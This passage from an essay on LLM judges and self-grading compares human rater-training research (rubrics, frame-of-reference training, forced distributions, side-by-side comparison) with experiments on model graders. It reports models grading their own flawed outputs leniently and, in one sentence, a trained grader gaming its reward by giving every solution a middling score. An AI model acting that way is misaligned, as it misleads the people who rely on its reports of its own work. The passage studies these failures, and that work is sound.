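Here *s* is the standard deviation of the model's scores, *t* is the standard deviation of the reference scores, and *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose the means are equal, *t* is 2, *s* is 1 and *r* is .5. The mean squared error is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, so the typical error is about 1.7 points.

Suppose "use the whole scale" doubles the spread of the model's scores without improving the correlation. The mean squared error rises to 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, and the typical error to 2 points. The correlation would have to rise to about .63 to keep the error from increasing. The range restriction has disappeared, but the scores are further from the truth because the instruction has also spread out the mistakes. The same thing may have happened to the trainees in Bernardin and Pence's study.

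The instruction "be strict" changes the difference in means. It helps if the model is too generous and the instruction lowers its scores by about the right amount. But if the model is one point too generous and the instruction lowers its scores by two points, they end up one point too low. Many judges start out too harsh, as Lyu and Thompson found with ratings of workplace tasks, and the instruction would make their scores less accurate.

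An instruction that lowers every score equally does little for a self-grading model, even if the reduction is the right size, because the developer could get the same decisions by raising the pass mark. To be more useful than that, the instruction has to lower the scores of bad work more than those of good work.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning to ignore prior scores, and it raised scores even when there was no prior score to ignore. The average alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a warning succeeds. Their experiment used text by another model, and Rajasekaran's instructions also applied to another agent's work. Those instructions improved the grading, but only after repeated comparisons between the grader's decisions and a person's judgment, which is closer to practice with feedback than to a general warning.

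To test how a warning affects self-grading, a developer needs a set of the model's own outputs with known results, including enough good ones to reveal excessive harshness. The model scores the set with and without the warning. Comparing the average scores shows whether the warning moved the average towards the reference, and comparing the AUROCs shows whether it made the model better at separating good outputs from bad.

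### Describing what earns each grade

Behaviourally anchored rating scales, which Smith and Kendall proposed in 1963, replace words such as "good" with descriptions of behaviour. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) used one to rate managers on five aspects of a conversation with a problem employee, such as resolving conflict. Each aspect had seven descriptions, ranging from poor to excellent.

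These scales have been disappointing. Borman compared five rating formats in the 1979 experiment, and none was consistently the most accurate. Pulakos suggested in 1983 that giving people a new form does not make them think in its categories, especially if they had no part in writing it. A written list of benchmarks was also not enough for at least some of the dog handlers in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* (2021).

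Training can make anchored scales more useful. In the 1984 experiment, 144 students used either the anchored scale or a form for reporting how often each behaviour had occurred. Ninety minutes of instruction and practice with the standards for each grade made ratings on the anchored scale more accurate. The same training did not help students who used the other form, who needed training in noticing and counting behaviours instead.

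A model has the whole rubric in its prompt every time it grades, so unfamiliarity should be less of a problem, but it may not interpret the descriptions as the human raters did. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested this on three large collections of student essays. Five open-weight models scored the essays with two prompts. One gave only the scale and the names of the qualities to score, such as "grammar". The other added the full rubric, which described what earned each score.

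Kucia and colleagues measured the models' agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five models. Bias is the model's average score minus the human average, so a negative number means the model graded more severely than the humans.

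| Essays | Agreement, names only | Agreement, full rubric | Bias, names only | Bias, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score (1–6) | .533 | .601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| Three separate scores (1–5) | .414 | .394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Six separate scores (1–5) | .321 | .235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |

For the single overall score, the full rubric removed most of the severity and some of the range restriction. The standard deviation of Llama's scores rose from 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 1.01 for the human scores. Agreement improved for all five models. Llama's share of exact matches also rose, from 17 to 47 percent, but some of that rise comes from formatting, because Llama must have given some fractional scores with the short prompt despite the instructions. Its average error with that prompt was 0.73, which would be impossible with so few exact matches if every score had been a whole number.

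When the models had to score several qualities, the full rubric usually made agreement worse. For example, Llama's scores for phraseology went from 0.74 to 1.07 points too low, and their spread shrank further. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with each other. Another possible reason is that the rubrics describe ideal English, while the raters made allowances for students who were still learning it. The prompts did not mention the students' age or first language.

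A rubric can reduce a model's average bias without improving agreement. For grammar, the full rubric reduced the model's severity from 1.04 to 0.95 points, but agreement fell from .203 to .163. The spread of the model's scores also fell, from 0.54 to 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the human scores, so the model was distinguishing less between the essays. For the content of essays in the collection with three scores, the rubric removed nearly all the bias (from +0.18 to +0.02) but hardly changed agreement (from .391 to .407).

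Adding a single sentence to a judge's prompt can sometimes serve much the same purpose as a rubric. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, judges rated four responses to each of 1,753 queries from 1 to 10, one response at a time. A judge was correct only if it scored the best response higher than the other three, so ties counted as mistakes. The standard prompt asked about general qualities like helpfulness, depth and creativity. The researchers added a sentence about what mattered most for each type of query. For mathematics, it told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer.

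The extra sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7 to 74.7 percent and increased the cost by about 10 percent. Accuracy rose most in mathematics, by 12 points. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each response eight times and the software averaged the results, the same sentence reduced its accuracy in mathematics from 89.0 to 75.3 percent. That drop is too large to dismiss as noise, even with only 183 mathematics problems. A developer who adds a criterion should therefore test it on the model that will use it.

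### Why an author can read a rubric generously

The judges in these experiments graded essays and responses they had not written. Khullar and colleagues provide some evidence that a detailed rubric does not prevent leniency in self-grading. GPT-5 used their detailed scale for code patches and was still lenient in the conversation where it had written the patches. Yes-or-no criteria do not always prevent leniency either, since Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed far more of its own failures than other models' failures.

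A grader must find a fault before it can use a rubric to decide how many points to deduct. Suppose a rubric gives a 5 to code that solves the core problem but mishandles unusual inputs, and a 9 to code that handles both. A model that overlooked empty files when it wrote the code may overlook them again when it grades, and so give the code a 9. A more precise description of a 9 won't prevent this unless it mentions empty files.

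Rubrics also leave room for interpretation. If the request is for a "brief" report, the model may treat three pages as brief while writing it. If it then grades the report in the same conversation, that interpretation is still in its context, and the model can use it as the standard. It can also give itself credit for covering the costs because its plan included them, even if the finished text barely mentions them.

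Splitting a grade into checklist items can leave leniency in place, because some items still depend on interpretation. Suppose a report clearly meets five of ten items, clearly fails one, and could be judged either way on the other four. A reader who accepts two of those four gives the report a 7, and an author who accepts all four gives it a 9, though both have followed the checklist.

If a model misunderstands a request and then writes its own rubric, the rubric will probably contain the same misunderstanding, so a wrong answer can meet every item. A model that writes the rubric after the answer can also choose criteria that the answer already satisfies. Writing the rubric first prevents this, but the rubric will still omit any requirement the model doesn't know about.

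Models made large gains in *RefineBench* once they saw its checklists, which suggests that such missing requirements matter, although the experiment measured revision rather than scoring. Much of the checklists' value probably came from information that the models would not have put in their own checklists.

The safest rubric items are therefore those that can be checked without relying on the author's opinion. "The program returns an error message when the file is empty" is better than "the program handles errors well", because software can run the program on an empty file. Where no such test exists, the grader can at least quote the passage that meets each requirement so another reader can check it.

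### Practice on examples with agreed scores

Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, teaches raters to apply a shared standard. Cotten (2004), in *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes*, describes the usual steps:

1. The trainees study the job and discuss what it requires.
2. They rate some examples and write down their reasons.
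3. The trainer gives them the experts' ratings and the reasons for those.
4. The group discusses where its ratings differed from the experts' and why.

The method is still in use. *Teaching raters to see* (2026), an article on assessment in health professions education, also describes it as combining contrasting examples, practice ratings, feedback and discussion.

The evidence is much better for this training than for warnings. Cotten describes a 1984 experiment in which the training produced more accurate ratings than either error training or no training. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of the early studies. They estimated that the training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, according to Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater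 training?* If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80 percent of untrained raters.

Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and found a smaller effect of 0.50, which would put the average trained rater ahead of about 69 percent of untrained ones. The training improved differential accuracy more than any other measure of accuracy, so it helps raters see who is better at what as well as bringing down a high average.

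Knowing about rating errors is a different skill from rating accurately. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues gave students one of several kinds of training. Those who learned about rating errors did better on a test about biases, but those who received a combination of all the methods came closest to the experts' assessments of an employee's main tasks. This seems to contradict Pulakos, who found that combining two methods worked less well than accuracy training alone. The newer study is weak evidence against the older one because it had only 15 to 19 students in each group.

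Practice and feedback may be the most important parts of rater training. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested each component separately against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback strengthened the effect. Instruction about the standards improved agreement between raters but not their accuracy. Discussion with other trainees may be unnecessary. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train in a group or at their own pace with individual help from a trainer, and the two groups were about equally accurate on 50 test essays.

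The usual counterpart of rater training for a model is a prompt that contains scored examples. The two are only partly alike, because the prompt gives the model the right scores immediately, so it doesn't rate the examples first and then learn why its ratings were wrong. Some of the benefit to people may also not carry over to models. People often rate performance from memory, and clear categories help them notice and remember what matters, whereas a model has the work in front of it when it grades.

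### One graded example in the prompt

The study that tested one-sentence criteria also tested graded examples on the same 1,753 queries. For each query, it showed GPT-5.4 one or two scored responses to another query of the same type. Three versions used a good response, a bad response or one of each. A fourth used an example from a different type of query, to test whether the example had to be relevant.

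| Example in the prompt | Accuracy with one score | Accuracy with eight scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another type of query | 72.4% | 81.7% |

When the judge gave one score per response, a bad example helped most, but by only 2.1 points. The margin of error on the baseline figure is also 2.1 points, so the differences between the four versions may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a known bad response makes a useful contrast. The irrelevant example helped as much as the good one, which suggests that the judge learned little about the standards for a particular kind of task.

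When the software averaged eight scores per response, examples made almost no difference, and including a bad example raised the cost from 5.0 to 5.6 times that of the standard method. The one-sentence criterion was better value, with 83.6 percent accuracy at 5.3 times the standard cost. Adding a bad example and a second, smaller judge to that criterion raised the cost to 6.8 times the standard and lowered accuracy to 82.6 percent.

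This was a limited imitation of frame-of-reference training, which uses agreed scores, because GPT-5.4 had scored each example itself in a single attempt. If it scored an example too generously, it then saw that generous score as the standard. Such an example might make a judge more consistent, but it can't correct an error the judge made when scoring it.

The test also could not detect leniency. A judge counted as correct if it put the best response first, so an example that raised or lowered all four scores equally would not have changed the result. With the physics essays, examples corrected much of the error in the level of the scores but did not fix their order.

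### Thirty graded examples of clock drawings

Examples worked better in a test that used more of them, with scores given by people. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) studied the Clock Drawing Test, which doctors use to look for signs of cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock that shows 11:10, and a trained rater scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues chose 100 drawings for each score from a large American survey of older people, except for a score of 0, which had only 97 available.

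The balanced selection makes range restriction easy to see, because a narrow range of scores can't be due to similar drawings. The table compares four language models with an image model that the researchers trained on other drawings from the survey. In the last two columns, a score of 3 or less counts as a sign of impairment.

| Rater | Average error | Within one point | Impaired drawings flagged | Healthy drawings cleared |
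|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained image model | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 was within one point of the human score as often as the trained model was, but that measure hides many errors at the ends of the scale. GPT-5 scored 57 of the 97 worst drawings as 1 instead of 0. It gave 60 of the 100 best drawings a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini gave just three of them a 5. The same pattern appeared in a separate set of 386 drawings from patients in Thailand.

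Zhang and colleagues call this a central tendency effect. Some of it is unavoidable, because a mistaken score for a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be too high, and one for a drawing that deserves a 5 can only be too low. The same limit applies to the trained model, but errors towards the middle made up 25.6 percent of its scores, compared with 34.0 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 therefore had an additional tendency towards the middle, but it was smaller than its scores at the ends suggest.

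It is less clear that GPT-5 was avoiding the highest score. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that humans scored 4, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it could use the top score but was reluctant to. But it gave a 5 to slightly fewer of the drawings that humans scored 5. A reluctant rater who could tell a 4 from a 5 would still give more 5s to the better drawings. The figures suggest that GPT-5 could not tell them apart, or that the human scores did not separate them reliably.

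Central tendency also doesn't explain the last column of the table. Scoring a 5 as a 4 does not change the result, because both count as healthy, so Gemini must have given a 3 or less to 72 percent of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5. In a screening programme, such severity towards good drawings would send many healthy people for further tests.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. One added 30 drawings with their scores, five for each point on the scale. The other removed the medical language, in case it was making the models cautious. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

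| Prompt | Average error | Within one point | Correct when the score should be 0 | Correct when the score should be 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical language | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples closed about three quarters of the gap in average error between GPT-5 and the trained model. They helped far more at the top of the scale than at the bottom, where GPT-5 still scored nearly 60 percent of the worst drawings incorrectly. Gemini and Claude also still favoured the middle of the scale when given the examples.

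Removing the medical language made the scores worse, so caution about medical judgments probably didn't cause the problem. However, the new prompt also changed the grading instructions. The standard prompt told the model to follow the survey's criteria and published definitions, while the new one told it to judge how accurately the drawing showed a clock at 11:10. Omitting the reference to the criteria, or emphasizing the time more strictly, could explain why GPT-5 almost stopped giving 5s.

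Neither change tested a properly anchored scale. The prompt described scores of 1 to 3 as severely, moderately and mildly distorted, and 4 as reasonably accurate. Behavioural anchors are meant to replace vague labels like these. A description such as "all twelve numbers are present, but one hand points to the wrong place" might have helped the models separate neighbouring scores. The prompt also asked for only the score, so the experiment does not show whether written reasoning would have reduced the errors.

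In the earlier tests, raters graded clocks drawn by patients and essays and responses written by other students and models, so the results provide little evidence about how graded examples affect self-grading. Examples for a self-grading model should probably include some of its own convincing failures, each with a score from a test or a person and an explanation of what went wrong. Examples by weaker authors might teach it only to spot mistakes that it doesn't make. If the model scores the examples itself, they will pass on its existing leniency.

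## Forced distributions and side-by-side grading

Warnings, rubrics and graded examples leave a rater free to give everyone the same grade. A forced distribution prevents this by fixing the share of people who must receive each grade, as when a teacher grades on a curve. A less strict method has the rater consider several people together and score each in light of the others. Developers can try both with a language model, by stating in the prompt how common each grade should be and by showing the model two or more outputs at once.

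### Curves and caps at work

In 2023, 96 percent of the US government's senior executives received top ratings and less than 1 percent were rated below "fully successful", according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for federal agencies, responded by allowing forced distributions for these executives. In *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), then announced that the ban on forced distributions would end for many other federal employees in August 2026, and that OPM could require agencies to follow a standard distribution. In September, OPM capped high ratings at 40 percent, calling the cap "a ceiling, not a target", according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance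 ratings for federal employees* (2026). Unlike a full curve, a cap limits high grades without requiring any low ones.

General Electric and Microsoft dropped forced distributions after the practice damaged morale, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Show me the data*, which opposes the OPM rules. It argues that employees who compete for a limited number of top grades have a reason to hoard information and undermine their colleagues.

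Most research on forced distributions examines their effect on staff, and much less examines whether the grades are accurate. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005) simulated companies that dismissed a fixed share of their lowest-rated employees every year for 30 years. According to a summary on the press-release service Newswise, the average potential of the workforce rose by about 16 percent a year in the first two years, by 2 percent in year six, and not at all after year 20. The improvement came from replacing people, and the reliability of the ratings was an input to the simulation, so the results can't show whether a forced distribution makes ratings more accurate.

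*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) reports an experiment in which supervisors rated workers whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Productivity was 6 to 12 percent higher when supervisors had to differentiate their grades than when they could grade freely. The effect was less clear among participants who had already worked under free grading, and the forced distribution did harm when workers could easily sabotage each other. Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that had made this comparison.

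These productivity results concern incentives, so they can't carry over to a model that grades finished work. People may work harder when they expect it to affect their pay, but grading on a curve doesn't improve an answer that has already been written.

In two experiments reported in *Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems* (Bull, Schleicher and Green, 2008), raters found a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than an ordinary scale, especially when the people they rated differed little. The difficulty, though not the concern about fairness, has a counterpart in language models, because a model that must give five different grades to five equally good outputs has to invent differences.

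### What a comparison cancels

The evidence on accuracy is better for comparison without a fixed share for each grade. In *Is It All Relative?*, Goffin and Olson (2011) reviewed research in industrial-organizational, social and personality psychology. They found that comparative ratings, which place a person relative to others, were better than absolute ratings at measuring what they were meant to measure. Their argument covers self-ratings as well as ratings of others.

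Part of the advantage of side-by-side grading may be that it cancels an error shared by both scores. Suppose each score contains two random errors, both with a standard deviation of half a point. One comes from how strictly the rater applies the scale on that occasion, and the other is specific to the piece of work. If the rater grades two pieces on separate occasions, all four errors affect the difference between the scores, which then has a standard deviation of one point. If the rater grades them together, the strictness error is the same for both and cancels, so the standard deviation falls to 0.71. For two pieces whose true quality differs by one point, the chance of putting them in the wrong order drops from 16 to 8 percent. The cancellation improves only the order of the scores and doesn't reduce leniency.

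### Chief executives in quintiles

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested both methods on GPT-5-mini in three rating tasks, each with a more objective standard than the one before. In the first, the model rated the 2024 performance of 501 chief executives of S&P 500 companies. The prompt gave only the executive's name and company.

One version of the scale used words, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". The other described a distribution, with a 5 for an executive among the best 20 percent in the S&P 500, a 4 for one in the next 20 percent, and so on down to a 1 for the worst 20 percent. The table compares the model's ratings with human workplace ratings that Rilke and Sliwka collected from earlier studies.

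| Share of ratings (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, survey of large US companies | 0.0 | 2.0 | 31.0 | 46.0 | 23.0 |
| US managers in one multinational | 0.0 | 1.5 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5-mini on chief executives, scale in words | 0.0 | 0.4 | 60.6 | 36.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-mini on chief executives, scale in quintiles | 0.2 | 3.4 | 49.3 | 33.6 | 13.5 |

GPT-5-mini's quintile ratings are too lenient, because it put only one executive in the bottom fifth of the group, which must contain about 100. Its ratings on the verbal scale look almost exactly like those of the managers in the multinational, but they might be fair, since people who run S&P 500 companies may well exceed expectations.

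Ignorance could explain some of this. A rater who knows little about an executive minimizes the likely error by choosing the middle grade, and 501 such guesses would leave the ends of the scale empty. But those guesses should average 3, and GPT-5-mini's grades averaged 3.57, so it was lenient as well as cautious. Its average had been only 3.41 on the scale in words. Describing the distribution raised the average because the model added many more 5s than 1s and 2s.

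Rilke and Sliwka also had the model rate three or five executives in one prompt. The ratings spread out more, but the model still put only four executives (0.8 percent) in the bottom fifth when it rated five at a time. The average rose again, by 0.11 points on the quintile scale and 0.21 on the verbal scale. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to avoid low ratings from text about business leaders, which tends to be positive, but they did not test this.

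### Job applications by the same model

The second task is closer to self-grading. GPT-5-mini wrote 540 short job applications for three entry-level positions, with each prompt asking for a quality level chosen at random from five. A separate instance of GPT-5-mini, with a fresh context, then graded the applications without seeing the intended level. Because GPT-5-mini wrote all of them, the experiment can't separate self-bias from general leniency.

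Rilke and Sliwka's regressions can be used to calculate how far the grades were from the intended quality. The table assumes an average intended quality of 3, the expected average when five levels are equally likely. Grades that are too low count as negative in the surplus but, like all misses, as positive in the error.

| Scale | Applications per prompt | Average surplus | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
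| Words | 1 | +0.71 | 0.75 |
| Words | 3 | +0.59 | 0.67 |
| Words | 5 | +0.45 | 0.51 |
| Quintiles | 1 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| Quintiles | 3 | +0.58 | 0.68 |
| Quintiles | 5 | +0.19 | 0.53 |

When the model graded one application at a time, the surplus was almost as large as the error, so nearly every mistake was too generous. Describing the distribution hardly changed this. Across all group sizes, the quintile scale reduced the average error by a statistically insignificant 0.013 points, while grading in groups of five reduced it by 0.195.

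With groups of five and the quintile scale, close to 20 percent of the applications received each grade, as the prompt specified. But the grades were no more accurate than those from groups of five on the scale in words, so a developer who looked only at the distribution would have wrongly thought the problem solved. Most of the surplus was gone, but about a third of the remaining error came from grades that were too low.

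The intended quality is also a weaker reference than a test result, because it is only what the prompt asked for. If GPT-5-mini can't write an application bad enough for the bottom fifth, a grade of 2 for its worst applications may be correct.

Joint grading lowered the average for applications and raised it for chief executives. Rilke and Sliwka conclude that it corrects whichever bias is dominant, so that ratings clustered in the middle spread upwards and inflated ones come down. This fits both results fairly well, but the executives' average was already above 3, the correct average on a quintile scale, and joint grading moved it further away. Two tasks are too few to predict whether joint grading would raise or lower the average on a third.

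### When the work comes with a count

Leniency disappeared in the third task. Rilke and Sliwka used data from an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka, in which workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images spread over ten pages. The prompt gave GPT-5-mini the number of images a worker had typed correctly on one random page of ten, along with the workers' average score of 42.5 out of 100 and the standard deviation of 15.5.

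| Share of ratings (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale in words | 7.7 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 17.7 | 5.8 |
| Scale in quintiles | 22.3 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

Both averages were within 0.05 points of 3. The model still favoured the middle of the verbal scale, which doesn't define how good a worker must be to "exceed expectations". On the quintile scale, it spread its ratings almost evenly, even though it rated each worker in a separate prompt.

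Rilke and Sliwka then asked for an estimate of each worker's total out of 100, as the human supervisors in the original experiment had given. The model's ratings followed this rule almost perfectly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page seen

For a worker with 3 out of 10 on that page, the rule gives 36, about halfway between 30 and the general average of 42.5. This is close to the best possible estimate, even though it looks like central tendency. One page is a noisy sample, and a worker with a bad page has probably done better on the others. Ratings that vary less than the evidence are an error only when the rater should have given the evidence more weight.

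The human supervisors gave ratings almost 10 points higher when they knew that the rating would determine the worker's bonus. The same information did not change GPT-5-mini's ratings. Without a bonus, the supervisors' average ratings were close to the model's, but individual supervisors gave very different ratings for the same page. The model's average error was 8.9 points smaller than theirs without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one.

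The model had to interpret a count, which is much easier than judging quality. A coding agent could receive similar information, such as how many tests its patch passed and how many its patches usually pass. An essay has no such count, so the results for chief executives are a better guide to what happens when a model grades one.

### A described distribution and an enforced quota

The quintile scale only described a distribution, and GPT-5-mini could depart from it. With an enforced quota, software would reject any set of grades that didn't have the required share of each grade, or would ask for a ranking and assign the grades itself. The quota would guarantee the spread that the chief executives' ratings lacked, but it would also force some wrong grades in a small batch.

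Suppose a program draws five outputs at random from a large collection and requires one of each grade from 1 to 5, with each grade standing for a fifth of the collection. The quota suits the batch only if it happens to contain one output from each fifth:

5! ÷ 5⁵ = 120 ÷ 3,125 = 3.8 percent

The chance that it contains nothing from the bottom fifth is

(4 ÷ 5)⁵ = 33 percent

so in a third of batches, the output that receives the 1 doesn't deserve it. In another third (with some overlap), nothing deserves the 5.

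Under this quota, even a grader that ranked every batch perfectly would give the right grade only half the time, and its grades would be off by 0.59 points on average. GPT-5-mini didn't rank the job applications perfectly, but its grades were off by 0.53 points because it could give two applications in the same group a 5 when both seemed to deserve it.

Larger batches reduce the problem. If a perfect grader ranks 50 outputs at once and gives each grade to ten of them, the average error falls to 0.20 points. Evans (2018), in *Simulation-based analysis and optimization of the United States Army performance appraisal system*, found the same kind of effect in a simulation based on Army personnel data. The Army also limits the top grades that raters can give within small groups. When the average number of officers under each rater was reduced from fifteen to five, the system misidentified 60 percent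 more officers.

A quota makes even less sense for several attempts at the same task, because they aren't a random sample of a model's work. They may all be right if the task is easy, or all wrong if it is hard.

### Two answers side by side

Grading answers side by side can improve ordinary scores without a target distribution. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues tested this in *MENLO* (2025) with answers in 47 language varieties. Speakers of each variety rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone, and eight models then graded the same answers. Other models had written most of the answers, so the results are evidence about model judges rather than self-grading.

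Each judge graded either one answer, one answer after seeing three graded examples, or two answers to the same request. The table shows how well some of the judges matched the human grades, measured by macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the five grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one.

| Judge | One answer | One answer, three graded examples | Two answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
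| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9 | 30.5 | 37.5 |
| o3 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

All eight judges did best when they graded two answers together, even without being told what grade either answer deserved. The gain was larger still for ranking the answers. GPT-4.1's grades agreed with the human grades about which answer was better, or that the two were tied, for 41.7 percent of pairs when it graded them separately and 59.2 percent when it graded them together. Three graded examples had raised agreement only from 41.7 to 44.0 percent.

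Seeing a second answer also partly substituted for a rubric. A detailed rubric raised average macro-F1 by 4.3 points when judges saw one answer, but by only about 1 point when they saw two.

Some of the improvement may come from copying the human procedure. The people who supplied the reference grades also saw the two answers together, so their grades include any contrast effect, such as marking a decent answer down because the other was excellent. Only a judge that sees both answers can reproduce that effect. Agreement with the human grades was still low for all of these judges.

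### Ranking a model's own attempts

Singh and colleagues ran the clearest test of comparison in self-grading. A model wrote up to 16 solutions to a problem, then chose one. In the baseline, the model scored each solution alone from 1 to 10, and the program kept the highest-scoring one. In the alternative, the model saw two solutions at a time and scored each on the same scale. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was right.

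| Task and model | Scored alone | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests, GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Programming contests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Real software faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

The last row covers 300 faults, with eight patches for each. Keeping the first patch without any grading would have fixed 26.3 percent of the faults. Scoring the patches alone fixed six more faults than that, and comparing them fixed 21 more.

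Bunched scores explain part of the difference. On one problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave a 10 to 12 of its 16 solutions, though only four of the 16 were right, and the program kept a wrong one. On another problem, only one solution was right. When the model scored solutions one at a time, it gave the right one an 8 and a wrong one a 10, but the right one won its comparisons. In this second case, comparing solutions changed their ranking rather than just breaking a tie.

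A bonus that the model gives to all its own solutions doesn't affect its choice between them, but it biases comparisons with another model's solutions.

Comparing every pair of 16 solutions would take 120 calls to the model. Singh and colleagues used at most 48. Their program first makes sure that each solution meets a few others, then pairs solutions with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. It weights each result by the margin:

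weight = difference between the two scores ÷ 9 (with a small minimum)

A solution that beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 7 to 8 has won only half its comparisons. But when each result is weighted by its margin divided by 9, its record is 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.11) = 0.86. On one set of 131 programming problems, this way of choosing pairs solved 76.3 percent and random pairing solved 72.5 percent, a difference of five problems. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing solutions at all rather than from how the pairs are chosen.

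With the same total of 64 calls for writing and grading, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33 percent on the programming tasks when it scored solutions alone and 45 percent when it compared them, so extra calls do not explain the benefit either. The gain came mostly from difficult problems. For GPT-OSS-20B, comparison raised accuracy on the hardest group from 40.2 to 63.9 percent, while on easy problems almost any solution it picked was right.

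Singh and colleagues also trained a model to write and compare solutions, but their training caused central tendency. When they rewarded the grader for scores close to the truth, it learned to give every solution a middling score, because such a score is never very wrong. They fixed this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale where a right solution counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. After training, the model that learned to compare solutions solved 53.9 percent of one set of problems, while a model trained to score each solution on its own solved 47.4 percent.

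Other studies give partial support. *Score × Decoder* (2026) tested several ways to rank a model's answers to the same question without outside information. Asking the model to verify its own answers separated right from wrong better than the alternatives on both models tested, although for one of them a score based on the answer's probability was nearly as good at picking the top answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) put eight solutions through a knockout tournament in which several verifiers, each judging one aspect of quality, voted on every match. This method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject, but some of the improvement may have come from using several verifiers rather than from comparing solutions side by side.

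*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) found no advantage in asking a model simply to choose between two versions of a test scenario. Selection worked about equally well when the model wrote down a probability or when software read one from the model's tokens. The written probability expressed a preference rather than a grade for quality, so the result is only weak evidence about scores for single outputs.

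### The order of the answers

Side-by-side grading introduces position bias because one answer must come first, a problem that scoring a single answer doesn't have. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues showed judges pairs of nearly equal answers by other models, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the same answer both times for 87 percent of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 84 percent, and Llama-3.3-70B for 54 percent, which is about chance. DeepSeek-R1 did so for only 21 percent, so far below chance that it was probably choosing by position.

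These pairs were deliberately close, and position should matter less when one answer is clearly better. But the final rounds of a selection system consist mostly of close pairs.

A developer can run each comparison in both orders. If the judge gives scores and always adds the same bonus to whichever answer comes first, averaging the two runs cancels the bonus exactly. If the judge only names a winner, the developer can count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. Both methods double the number of calls. Randomising the order, as Whitehouse and colleagues did, requires no extra calls. It prevents position from systematically favouring any answer, but individual comparisons still contain the error.

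Position also matters in longer lists. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested judges that checked a whole list of criteria in one call instead of one criterion per call. Accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the two judges, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient, and its verdicts shifted with a criterion's place in the list. The experiment batched criteria, not outputs, so it doesn't contradict the gains from comparison, but batches of outputs could have the same problem. When a model scores several outputs in one call, its earlier scores are also in its context as it scores the rest. Five outputs can be ordered in 120 ways, but five rotations put each output in each position once.

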